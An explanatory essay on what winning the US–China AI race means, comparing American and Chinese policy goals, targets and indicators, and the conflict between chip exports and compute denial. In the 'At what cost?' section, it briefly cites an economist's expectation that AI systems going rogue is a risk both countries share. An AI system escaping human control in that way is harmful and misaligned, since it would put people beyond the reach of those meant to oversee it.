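# What Winning Means in National AI Competition: Setting Goals and Measuring Success

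## The AI race and why a win needs defining

The AI race is the competition among states, and the companies they depend on, to build the most capable artificial intelligence and put it to use. The United States and China are the main competitors. Analysts began writing about a race in military AI in the mid-2010s, and the wider contest escalated from 2023, after ChatGPT and similar systems showed the public what large language models could do. Politicians often promise to win the race but seldom define a win, and without a definition nobody can check whether they have kept the promise.

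### Who competes, and with what

Harvard economist Jason Furman counts two major players in the AI economy. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), he says Europe has an "OK" model at the frontier, which consists of the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time, but he does not think Europe is in the running. Heather West, who leads the geotechnology practice at the consultancy Eurasia Group, instead sees several races going on at once. She told Alex Kliment of the news outlet GZERO that the United States is winning the race for the most capable model, China the race for diffusion and Europe the race for regulation. Diffusion is the spread of AI into everyday use by firms, households, government and other countries. A country can lead at the frontier and trail in diffusion, because a cheaper model that handles most tasks about as well may attract more users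 than the best one.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China build nearly all of these models. Their interests only partly overlap with those of their governments. Furman points out that the location of the frontier matters a good deal for stock-market value, and so for shareholders, while the economy as a whole depends much more on how people use the technology in their jobs. Governments also clash with their own leading companies. Scribner (2026) recalls in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stalled the release of its Mythos model. It is therefore unclear whether an American company's success counts as a win for the United States.

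Models are one layer of the AI stack, the field's term for what an AI service needs: energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. Each layer limits the one above it. A model needs compute, the computing power available to train and run it, which depends mainly on how many advanced chips a developer has and how good they are. The chips sit in data centres, which need electricity, water, network connections and land. West thinks Canada and the Gulf states could become serious contenders on the strength of these lower layers alone.

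No country owns the whole AI stack. Jared Cohen, president of global affairs at Goldman Sachs, traces the supply chain in Time's *The Complicated Stakes of the AI Race Between the U.S. and China*. The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which relies on German and Japanese parts. The United States and China also look strong at different layers. Cohen cites estimates that China's output of leading-edge AI chips is 3% of the American total, and a projection that China could have 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, roughly four times the combined capacity of all American nuclear plants. The list of layers also depends on the purpose of whoever writes it. In its AI Action Plan, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, the American government promises allies a "full AI technology stack"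 of hardware, models, software, applications and standards. Energy is not included because the plan is listing things to export.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers set by training. Many writers call such models "open-source", although the developer may keep the training data and code private. Most leading American models are closed, meaning that customers use them through the company's service and the company can cut off their access. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. West says that some foreign customers prefer to run a Chinese model on their own machines because they fear that Washington might suddenly put export controls on the American alternative.

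The other term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions differ widely. Cohen describes AGI as capacities "beyond human knowledge and cognition", which is closer to what others call superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. A government that promised to reach AGI or superintelligence first could therefore claim success at very different times, including today, depending on the definition it used.

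### Goals, strategies and indicators

Much of the confusion about winning comes from mixing up goals, strategies and indicators. A goal is an outcome somebody wants. A strategy is a way of achieving it. An indicator is a quantity somebody measures to judge progress toward the goal.

Suppose a woman of sixty has the goal of being able to walk in the hills with her grandchildren when she is seventy. Her strategy is to walk to work and eat less, and her indicator is her weight on the bathroom scale. The scale is cheap and precise, but it can mislead her, because her weight will drop if she falls ill and may not change while her legs grow stronger. If after a year she cares only about the number, she has replaced her goal with her indicator, and she may start skipping meals, which would lower her weight but make her less able to walk in the hills.

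A government can make the same swap. Suppose it wants its people to be richer and safer. Its strategy might be to keep its companies at the frontier, and its indicator might be the frontier lead, which is how far its best models are ahead of a rival's, usually measured in months. The lead is far easier to track than prosperity or security, since every new model brings new test scores while changes in the other two take years to show. After a while, officials talk about the lead rather than their original goals. But *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit unless somebody has worked out how to turn the advantage into one.

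A government may want to lead in AI for its own sake, for example for prestige or to keep a rival from leading. That goal is coherent, but a government that holds it should say so, because it could achieve the goal fully without making any of its citizens better off.

West's interview shows how easily people lose sight of the goal. When Kliment asked her what the prize was for winning any of the races, she offered "World domination?" and added that she seriously thought this was part of the theory. The rest of her answer described strategies. The European Union's theory is that clear legal responsibilities give companies freedom to operate. The United States aims to stay at the frontier "at all costs". China accepts that its models trail by some months and makes them cheaper, easier to control and harder for anyone to take away. West is an informed analyst, so the fault may lie less with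 her than with the governments she was describing.

### Why "race" misleads

In a sporting race, the organisers set the finish line before the start, all the runners aim for it, and a referee decides who reached it first. One runner's effort does not make the race longer for the others.

An arms race has no finish line. Two or more states each try to have the strongest armed forces, so a gain by one gives the others a reason to build more. Britain and Germany competed this way at sea between 1897 and 1914. The growth of the German navy alarmed the British, and both countries spent heavily on dreadnoughts, a new class of battleship. No number of dreadnoughts would have counted as winning, because the target was always the other side's fleet plus a margin. The race lasted until the First World War broke out. After the war, the victorious Allies began a new one among themselves, which the Washington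 Naval Treaty halted for a time.

Competition in AI is closer to the arms race. Cohen expects that the AI races will not end "in one moment" and that leadership will often be partial and temporary. But AI also differs from battleships. Most of its uses are civilian, and a hospital in Chengdu that reads its scans more accurately leaves a hospital in Ohio no worse off. The competitors also learn from each other. Furman tells Americans to accept that China will copy what they figure out, and adds that Americans will copy from China too. A lead in AI may be harder to keep than a lead in battleships, and falling behind may do less harm.

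There is also no one to rule on who is ahead in AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the US Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, and a wake-up call for a country that might lose its lead. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated R1 as a model that had come out of nowhere and put China in front. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compared how officials and online publics in the two countries discussed DeepSeek, and found that they disagreed even about what its hardware showed. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia chips with specifications reduced to satisfy American export rules. US officials took this as proof that the controls leaked and that more were needed, while Chinese state media took it as proof that the blockade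 had failed. Engineers on the Chinese forum Zhihu celebrated too, but noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

Liu and Widder conclude that "who is winning?" is the wrong question. They argue that people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the resulting data centres and chip controls as evidence of the race. This cycle is plausible, and something similar happened in the Cold War, when perceived "gaps" in bombers and missiles helped increase arms budgets. Their stronger claim, that commentary about the race does not describe an existing fact, goes further than their evidence. Comparing how people talked about one model cannot show that no capability gap exists, and other people do measure such gaps. The comparison does show that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same event when they have not agreed beforehand on what would count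 as winning.

Chinese state media have also objected to the race framing. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Liang (2026) asks whether the leading technological powers can compete and cooperate without letting the rivalry harden into "domination or permanent confrontation". The question is fair, but it also suits the side that trails at the frontier. Readers should allow for that interest, as they should when the leading side insists that everything depends on being ahead.

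### Slogans without a prize

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin opened the Russian school year with a lesson on science. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) quotes his remark about AI, as translated by the state-funded outlet RT: "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." Putin named a prize here, but he didn't say how leading in AI would let a country rule the world or what such rule would look like. Few of the people who repeat the line mention that he also told the pupils it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how with the whole world. That promise is hard to reconcile with the idea of ruling through AI.

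On 13 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development and tighter rules, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" on his platform Truth Social. Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) reprints the full post, which also attacks Anthropic's chief executive, leakers and a supposed conspiracy against data centres, but doesn't say what the winner gets. Townhall, a conservative outlet, credits Trump with arguing that the race is about economic strength, military dominance and global power, but he mentions none of these in the remarks it quotes, so the writer seems to have added them.

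In Grabien's clip transcript *Trump: ‘We’re Beating China in A.I.’*, Trump says that whoever wins the AI race "is going to win AI", which is nearly a tautology. He also told an AI summit that "America is going to win it", in a quotation that the White House published. The official aims of the United States and other governments are more detailed than these slogans. But Trump used the "win AI" line to argue against new safeguards, and its vagueness suits that purpose well, because if the winner simply "wins", no sacrifice made to win can be too great.

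### Six questions for a definition

Stefan Bauschard, a newsletter writer, thinks the United States cannot just stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what leading in AI means, including on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long. A usable definition has to answer those questions and a few more.

1. Win what? The answer should be an outcome, such as higher incomes or safety from attack, or else an open admission that the lead itself is the goal. Bauschard wonders why so many people treat model capabilities as decisive while manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics fade into the background.

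2. Against whom? Trump's post claims a lead over China "and all others". The others include Taiwan and the Netherlands, without whose companies the leading American chips would not exist. A goal of staying ahead of China together with allies calls for different policies from a goal of staying ahead of everyone.

3. By when? A lead on one date differs from a lead that lasts ten years, and a promise with no date can never fail.

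4. By how much? In January 2026 Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, rated this half true for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, since experts put the lead in models at a few months. Whether a few months is a lot depends on the goal. Furman thinks that in cybersecurity and military espionage the second-best model may simply not work, while most of the economy can get by with something well short of the best.

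5. At what cost? The money alone runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Haste also tempts developers to cut corners on safety, and Furman expects the risk of AI systems going rogue to be a problem that both countries share. "At all costs", West's phrase for the American approach, leaves this question unanswered.

6. Judged by whom? Competitors who mark their own work tend to pass, and outsiders disagree because they measure different things. CEPA, a think tank on European policy, finds that capability and capital point to the United States, cost and industrial capacity to China, and battlefield adoption to Ukraine, where AI-enabled drones have raised the success rate of strikes from as low as 20% to as high as 80%. With that much choice, a government that picks its measure after the results are in can nearly always find one on which it won.

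## What the United States says it wants

U.S. administrations have published several statements of their aims in AI since 2021. The oldest is the most precise about what would count as success.

### From Schmidt's commission to Trump's order

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the government to organise itself to win the technology competition. Congress had created the commission to give advice, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The executive summary of its *Final Report* named China as the rival and warned that it could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It called for the Pentagon to reach "a state of military AI readiness" by 2025 and for the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. It also called for Congress to double non-defence funding for AI research every year to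 reach $32 billion a year by 2026.

These targets are easier to check than anything that came later, but they are harder to check than they look. The commissioners left Pentagon leaders to set the performance goals for readiness, so the department would have judged its own progress. They also complained that the United States relied almost entirely on foreign factories for its best chips, which leaves it unclear whose chips have to be two generations ahead. If TSMC's factories in Taiwan count, the United States could meet the target without making any advanced chips at home. The commission could also only advise, so no government had to adopt its numbers.

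In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden set three objectives: to lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build an international framework for governing it. He warned of losing ground to "strategic competitors" but named none in his objectives.

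Biden wrote that American success would depend on more than "the preeminence of United States technology and innovation". The country would also have to lead in shaping global norms and in institutions rooted in law and human rights. A country with the best models but no influence over how others used theirs would therefore fail at least half of his test. But Biden set no unit or threshold for either half, and he didn't say who would do the measuring. The closest he came to measuring success was telling his economic adviser to coordinate an assessment of the competitive advantage of American AI companies within 180 days. That deadline fell in April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

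On 23 January 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He also told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's 2023 order on AI, including the memorandum. The new order defines artificial intelligence by reference to a statute but does not define dominance. It names no rival and does not specify how large a lead the United States should have. Its only deadlines are for paperwork, such as 180 days for officials to write an action plan.

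The order gives human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as reasons for wanting dominance, which makes those three the stated goals and dominance the strategy for reaching them. But Trump did not ask anyone to check whether dominance was advancing those goals.

### One plan, four aims

The administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. In its introduction, which the blogger Ernest Chiang reproduces, officials compare the contest to the space race that America won. Schmidt's commission had rejected that comparison in its opening paragraph. Officials also argue that winning matters because the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". On its *AI Action Plan* web page, the White House promises "security" benefits instead of military ones.

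An ecosystem here presumably means the companies, developers and customers who build on one country's technology. "Largest" could refer to users, revenue or compute, and different countries may lead on each. The theory is most plausible for chips, because programmers who have learned Nvidia's software have a reason to stay with it. It is weaker for models, which customers can replace more easily than hardware. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* argues that differences of language and culture would stop the United States and its allies from simply switching to Chinese suppliers, even if Chinese AI were better. If that is right, two large ecosystems could coexist, each with its own standards, and having the larger one would matter less than the administration supposes.

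The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, contains at least four aims. One is to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world". Another is to have most of the world using American technology, so officials want to export the whole AI stack to any country willing to join an American "AI alliance". A third is for the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to keep their "global military preeminence". A fourth is to deny foreign adversaries advanced compute by tracking where chips end up and closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment.

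A country could achieve some of these aims and miss others. The United States could deny China every advanced chip, for example, without benefiting any American company or household. The aims can also conflict. The plan supports American open-weight models, which officials like because businesses and researchers worldwide might adopt them as standards. But Chinese companies can download them too, so releasing a good model attracts users abroad while also helping China catch up.

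Officials set no target for any of the four aims, so the plan does not define what would count as winning. It does assign American agencies to measure the competition. Defence and intelligence agencies are to compare how far American, competitor and adversary security services have adopted AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates models, is to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and "the state of international AI competition".

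On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed an order to promote exports of the American AI stack. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* explains that groups of companies put together "a full-stack technology package" of compute, data systems, models and applications, which the government promotes abroad. Under the plan, the Commerce Department collects the proposals, and bodies such as the Export-Import Bank help with the deals. The plan sets no target for the number of countries or packages. Brookings' contributors doubt that every buyer will want the whole package, since governments already worried about depending on the United States would prefer to choose which parts to buy.

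Later orders dealt with the rules for companies. In December 2025 Trump weakened state AI laws, arguing that global dominance required companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). Officials gave numerical measures of winning in speeches and interviews rather than in these orders.

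### Sacks's market-share test

David Sacks, a technology investor, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. At a conference in Washington on 10 June that year, he said that if in five years American technology was "say, 80 percent of global compute, that's winning in my view" (MeriTalk, *Sacks lays out how US can win AI race, warns of repercussions*). He repeated this test in Pittsburgh on 15 July, adding that if Huawei, China's leading chip designer, had 80% of the market in five years, "we did something very, very wrong" (Washington Examiner, *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, 2025).

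Sacks supplied much of what the official texts lack: a rival, a date in mid-2030, a number and a condition for failure. The word "say" suggests that he was giving an illustration, not a target, and he left a wide gap between winning and losing. If American companies held 60% and Huawei 30%, nobody would have won or lost. Between the two speeches, he also changed the measure from a share of the world's compute to a share of the AI market.

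The United States may already have passed the first version of the test. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that concentrates on risks from AI, put American production of AI computing power in 2026 at about 50 times China's. If those two were the only producers, the American share would be about 98%. Counting other producers and older chips would change that figure, but only a large change would bring it below 80%. If China's share rose tenfold by 2030, from about 2% to about 20%, the United States would still have about 80%, enough for Sacks to declare a win.

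Sacks's test also counts American chips in Chinese hands, including those on which Chinese companies train models to compete with American ones. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027, and all of that would count toward his 80%.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, took up the same idea in September 2025. "The metric is market share," he said in an interview, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He wanted most of the world to use the American stack, including chips, models and applications, and suggested counting tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Axios notes that this would be very hard to do for Chinese systems. Counting tokens would also produce a different result from counting chips. If a company in Jakarta runs a Chinese open-weight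 model on Nvidia hardware, the chips count toward the American share and the tokens toward the Chinese share.

### "Every month counts"

On 8 June 2026, after leaving office, Sacks told the television host Larry Kudlow that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Briefs Finance (2026) reports the remark and says he was warning against an "FDA for AI", meaning heavy regulation like that applied to medicines by the Food and Drug Administration. He had made a similar case at Davos in January, where he worried that 1,200 different state laws could cause America to lose the race.

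A year earlier, in 2025, he had estimated a shorter lead of three to six months. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models* cites a Reuters report of that estimate, which the White House clarified was about models, with Chinese chips still one to two years behind. He used that estimate to argue against strict regulation too, so his argument does not depend much on whether the lead is three months or nine.

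It depends on two other claims, that safety rules delay AI development by months and that a lost month does more harm than the rules prevent. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes both claims. He argues that well-designed rules often speed companies up by reducing uncertainty, and that leads in AI are too brief to justify any permanent loss of safety. For the second point, he cites a measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Sacks could reply that months matter precisely because leads are brief. Neither man can settle the dispute without saying what the United States would do with an extra month, and Sacks didn't address that in his remark to Kudlow.

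Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in April 2026 that if China was the casino, AI was "the table stakes", and added, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over." The Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* dates the remarks to 15 April. Curtis's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* reports that he put the American lead at three to six months at a Wall Street Journal event in Washington that week, which a second copy of the story dates to Tuesday 14 April. In business talk, table stakes are the minimum a player needs to take part. Taken literally, the image makes AI a requirement for entering some larger contest, but Bessent did not say what the prize in that contest was.

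In late May, Bessent told a White House briefing that China was second and "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. The South China Morning Post's *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* reports that on another occasion he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Without a stated purpose to judge the lead against, officials can call it substantial to reassure an audience or slim to alarm one.

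### The texts against the six questions

The table applies the six questions for a definition of winning to each text's stated aims and to Sacks's test. Only Biden limited how the aims could be pursued, by requiring safeguards and respect for rights.

| | Win what? | Against whom? | By when? | By how much? | At what cost? | Judged by whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | The technology competition; a military ready for AI | China | 2025 for the military | Two generations of chips | $32 billion a year for research by 2026 | Pentagon leaders, on readiness |
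| Biden's memorandum, 2024 | Leadership in trustworthy AI, national security and global norms | Unnamed "strategic competitors" | No date | No margin | No sum; safeguards and rights limit the means | Nobody named |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Global AI dominance | Nobody named | No date | No margin | No limit | Nobody named |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Best models, world adoption, military preeminence, denial of compute | Foreign adversaries, chiefly China | No date | No margin | No limit | CAISI assesses the competition, with no pass mark |
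| AI exports programme, as the plan describes it | Foreign adoption of the American AI stack | Rival suppliers | No date | No number | No sum | Nobody named |
| Sacks's test, June and July 2025 | Share of world compute, later of the AI market | China, especially Huawei | Mid-2030 | 80% | No limit | Sacks himself |

### Selling chips to China

The United States wants to sell its technology to the world and deny compute to China, and these aims conflict whenever a Chinese company wants to buy an American chip. The sale earns Nvidia money and may take a customer from Huawei. But it also gives a Chinese developer more compute, which it can use to train better models and shrink the American lead at the frontier.

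The officials who favoured sales described them as the way to win. In his June 2025 speech, Sacks said that diffusion "is how technology companies win" and criticised a Biden-era rule, by then rescinded, that would have curbed exports of advanced chips. Krishnan argued that American sales to China deprive Huawei of revenue and so slow its progress. Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025) reports that when advocates of a harder line objected, Sacks replied in an interview that he was a "China hawk" who wanted America to win. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper by the consultancy American Global Strategies, goes further, quoting the plan's sentence about the largest ecosystem and inferring that whoever ends up with that ecosystem will have a significant presence in the Chinese market.

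Supporters of denying adversaries advanced chips also spoke of winning. Schmidt's commission put its call for tighter export controls under the heading "Winning the Technology Competition". The administration's own plan treats keeping compute from adversaries as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". Even Sacks, in his speech praising diffusion, said he did not want advanced semiconductors going to America's global adversaries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that selling chips to China also defeats the aim of market share, because even older chips help Chinese companies improve the models that compete with American ones.

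A chip sale to China can raise the American market share only if chips are not scarce. Suppose the world makes 100 AI chips in a year, 90 of them American and 10 Chinese, and buyers want 150, so every chip sells. If Nvidia sends five chips to Shanghai instead of Virginia, the American share is still 90% and Huawei still sells its ten, but China has five more chips and the United States has five fewer. If Nvidia had unsold chips, the sale to Shanghai would raise the American share and might take an order from Huawei.

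The market in 2026 looked more like the first case. According to 80,000 Hours, Amazon did not expect to have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand that year or the next, so other buyers, mostly American, would have taken any chip that did not go to China. Huawei was also short of supplies. It could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. In those conditions, selling chips to China left the United States with less compute and won it little market share.

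The better argument for sales is that Huawei will find it harder to become a serious rival in the long run if Chinese developers stay with Nvidia. But that requires Beijing's cooperation, and in September 2025 the Chinese government told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Axios suggested that Beijing might have been persuaded by Krishnan's argument. If so, he was right that Nvidia's sales threatened Huawei, but his policy could not take advantage of that, because Beijing could protect Huawei's home market whatever Washington allowed. The Trump administration also weakened its own case by requiring Nvidia to hand over a share of its export sales to China, which, as Axios notes, takes money from the companies the administration wants to win.

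80,000 Hours objects that Sacks pushed in office to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. If every month of the lead counts, an official should want to close the channels through which China gets American chips. Sacks could answer that weakening Huawei protects the lead later, but he would then be accepting the loss of some months now for a future gain, as people who favour safety rules also ask. 80,000 Hours adds that The New York Times found he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped policy. Sacks says that ethics officials approved.

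In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it. During the May summit in Beijing, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip. Bessent said that he knew nothing of the approvals and that the Commerce Department handled such decisions, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

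According to 80,000 Hours, American rules still barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies almost two years after DeepSeek released R1, and barred sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese companies had meanwhile bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the export limits. The rules also allowed them to rent Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad, and they were doing so, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore.

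## What China and other governments say they want

The Chinese government sets numerical targets and deadlines for AI, which the American Action Plan does not do. The targets cover the size of China's AI industry and how widely AI is used in the country, but not how good China's best models should be.

### The three steps of 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its main AI strategy, the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, in July 2017. In DigiChina's English translation (2017), officials call AI "a new focus of international competition" and say they want to build a "first-mover advantage", but admit that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips. They set goals in three steps.

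| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications lead the world; China is its primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

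By its own account, China is well ahead of its goals for the size of its AI industry. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), the core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion) in 2025. That is three times the goal for that year and already above the goal for 2030. But it is not clear that officials now count the same companies that planners had in mind in 2017. On the day of Xinhua's report, President Xi Jinping said that what he called the "core smart economy industries" were worth at least 1 trillion yuan.

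Progress in technology is harder to judge because the planners chose no measure for becoming the world's primary innovation centre. A country's industry can pass a trillion yuan without the country achieving that status. Even in 2017, China's standing depended on what one counted, since officials ranked it second in the world in scientific papers and patents but conceded that it lacked original breakthroughs.

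### What the "AI Plus" targets count

In August 2025 the State Council's "AI Plus" policy shifted the focus from the size of the AI industry to the use of its products. CSET's translation of the policy, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), lists six fields that AI should enter: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have "fully entered" an intelligent economy and society, though the policy sets no numerical target for this stage.

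Journalists often make these percentage targets sound broader than they are. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the target as integrating AI into 90% of China's economy. The official text refers to agents and to devices such as AI-powered phones, connected cars, robots and wearables. It does not say what the 90% is a percentage of. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that no guidance exists on how to measure penetration.

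Suppose a furniture workshop in Foshan has twenty employees, and nineteen of them own phones with an AI assistant, but the workshop still designs, makes and sells chairs as it did in 2020. Its adoption rate is 95%, above the 2030 target, if officials count people who own a smart device, but zero if they count firms that use AI in production. The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* reports that the adoption rate in major Chinese industries had already exceeded 80% by July 2026. That figure describes industries, so it cannot show that China has met its target for devices and agents early.

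Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, a German institute that studies China, calls the targets aspirational. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, she explains that the central government uses them to show party officials and companies where to put their efforts. If she is right, Beijing could miss the 90% target without regarding the policy as a failure. She suggests that growth in output per worker in each industry would be more informative than a count of robots. It would also be a fairer test of the workshop in Foshan, which has plenty of AI phones but makes no more chairs than before.

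Plans for single industries are more concrete. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, another policy translated by CSET, commits officials to selecting 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" and sets a goal of having three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing. An outsider could count the enterprises and models, but officials would still decide which uses were deep enough.

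### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. The plan, translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has a chapter on spreading AI through the economy and society but does not include the 70% and 90% targets. AI adoption is also not among the plan's 20 main indicators, which include life expectancy, forest cover and grain capacity. The closest indicator is the core digital economy's share of GDP, which planners expect to rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. They mark it "anticipatory", meaning it is a forecast the government hopes will come true, while the forest and grain indicators are binding.

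Readers disagree about how ambitious the plan is. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid to lead in AI and other technologies, and reports that many researchers found the plan confident. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls its tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 smartest language models on one index. The text supports both readings, because planners want China to lead or share the lead in more fields of science and technology but do not promise to have the best AI models.

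They are firmer about independence. The plan calls for an "independent, controllable" ecosystem of hardware and software, and its chapter on industry calls for better advanced chipmaking and high-density memory. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi (2025) found in *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* that China was pursuing self-reliance at every level of the technology. Arcesati thinks self-reliance remains Beijing's top goal even when Washington allows sales of good American chips. She expects the government to permit foreign chips for the most demanding work while Huawei and others gradually catch up. On that reading, China's cool response to Nvidia's H200 was consistent with its goal, although it deprived Chinese developers of compute they badly needed.

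### The offer to other countries

China also wants other countries to use its AI and to help write the rules for it. Xinhua puts total downloads of Chinese open-weight models at more than 10 billion. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one engineer may download a model fifty times while testing it, and a hospital that runs one copy for years adds only one download.

Beijing's policy of openness predates its present position, although openness does suit a country that trails at the frontier. The State Council listed "open-source and open" among its basic principles in 2017, years before DeepSeek released a model. The AI Plus policy goes further and treats AI as "an international public good". In July 2025, Beijing published the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for international cooperation on infrastructure, open-source models, technical standards and training for poorer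 countries, with the United Nations at the centre.

A year later Xi took up these themes at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he called for openness, human control of AI, respect for different civilisations and a larger role for the United Nations (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). "AI development should not be a solo performance by a single country," he said, and he objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security too far. He also announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had been founded in Shanghai. He promised that over five years China would give developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

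Anyone can check whether China keeps those two promises, but they measure what it provides, not what the recipients gain. A trainee counts towards the 5,000 whether or not she uses what she learned.

Xi then spoke at the September 2026 summit in New Delhi of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. In the first of two speeches, he proposed a joint effort to apply AI in industry and invited members to take an active part in the new organisation (Xi, 2026, *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session I*). The next day he said China would help found a BRICS open-source AI community, with cooperation on language models and training courses, according to Xinhua's *Highlights of Xi's remarks on BRICS cooperation* (2026).

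Other governments have given the offer a mixed reception. ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement, including Russia, Indonesia and Brazil but no European Union members. The summit's joint declaration omitted the open-source community, which the Indian outlet takes as a sign that India and others were not yet persuaded. The outlet may be right, but the omission is weak evidence because the declaration came out the day before Xi made the proposal.

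Beijing says it wants to keep AI under human control. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) explains that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. A foreign government can run an open-weight Chinese model without accepting that kind of control. If it also adopts Beijing's preferred rules, it may be accepting a larger role for the state than it wanted.

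### Is China racing to AGI?

Many Americans who talk about the AI race mean a race to AGI. Analysts disagree about whether China is in that race, partly because the claim that Beijing sees itself as competing with the United States in AI gets mixed up with the claim that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first.

The first claim is fairly well supported. Chinese officials wrote in 2017 of seizing the initiative in international competition, and the planners of 2026 want "strategic advantages" in applying AI to industry. Arcesati says Beijing presents AI both as a global public good and as "the ultimate weapon in international competition". But the contest she describes is mainly about putting AI to use, which she contrasts with the billions the United States is spending on superintelligence, so her evidence gives little support to the second claim.

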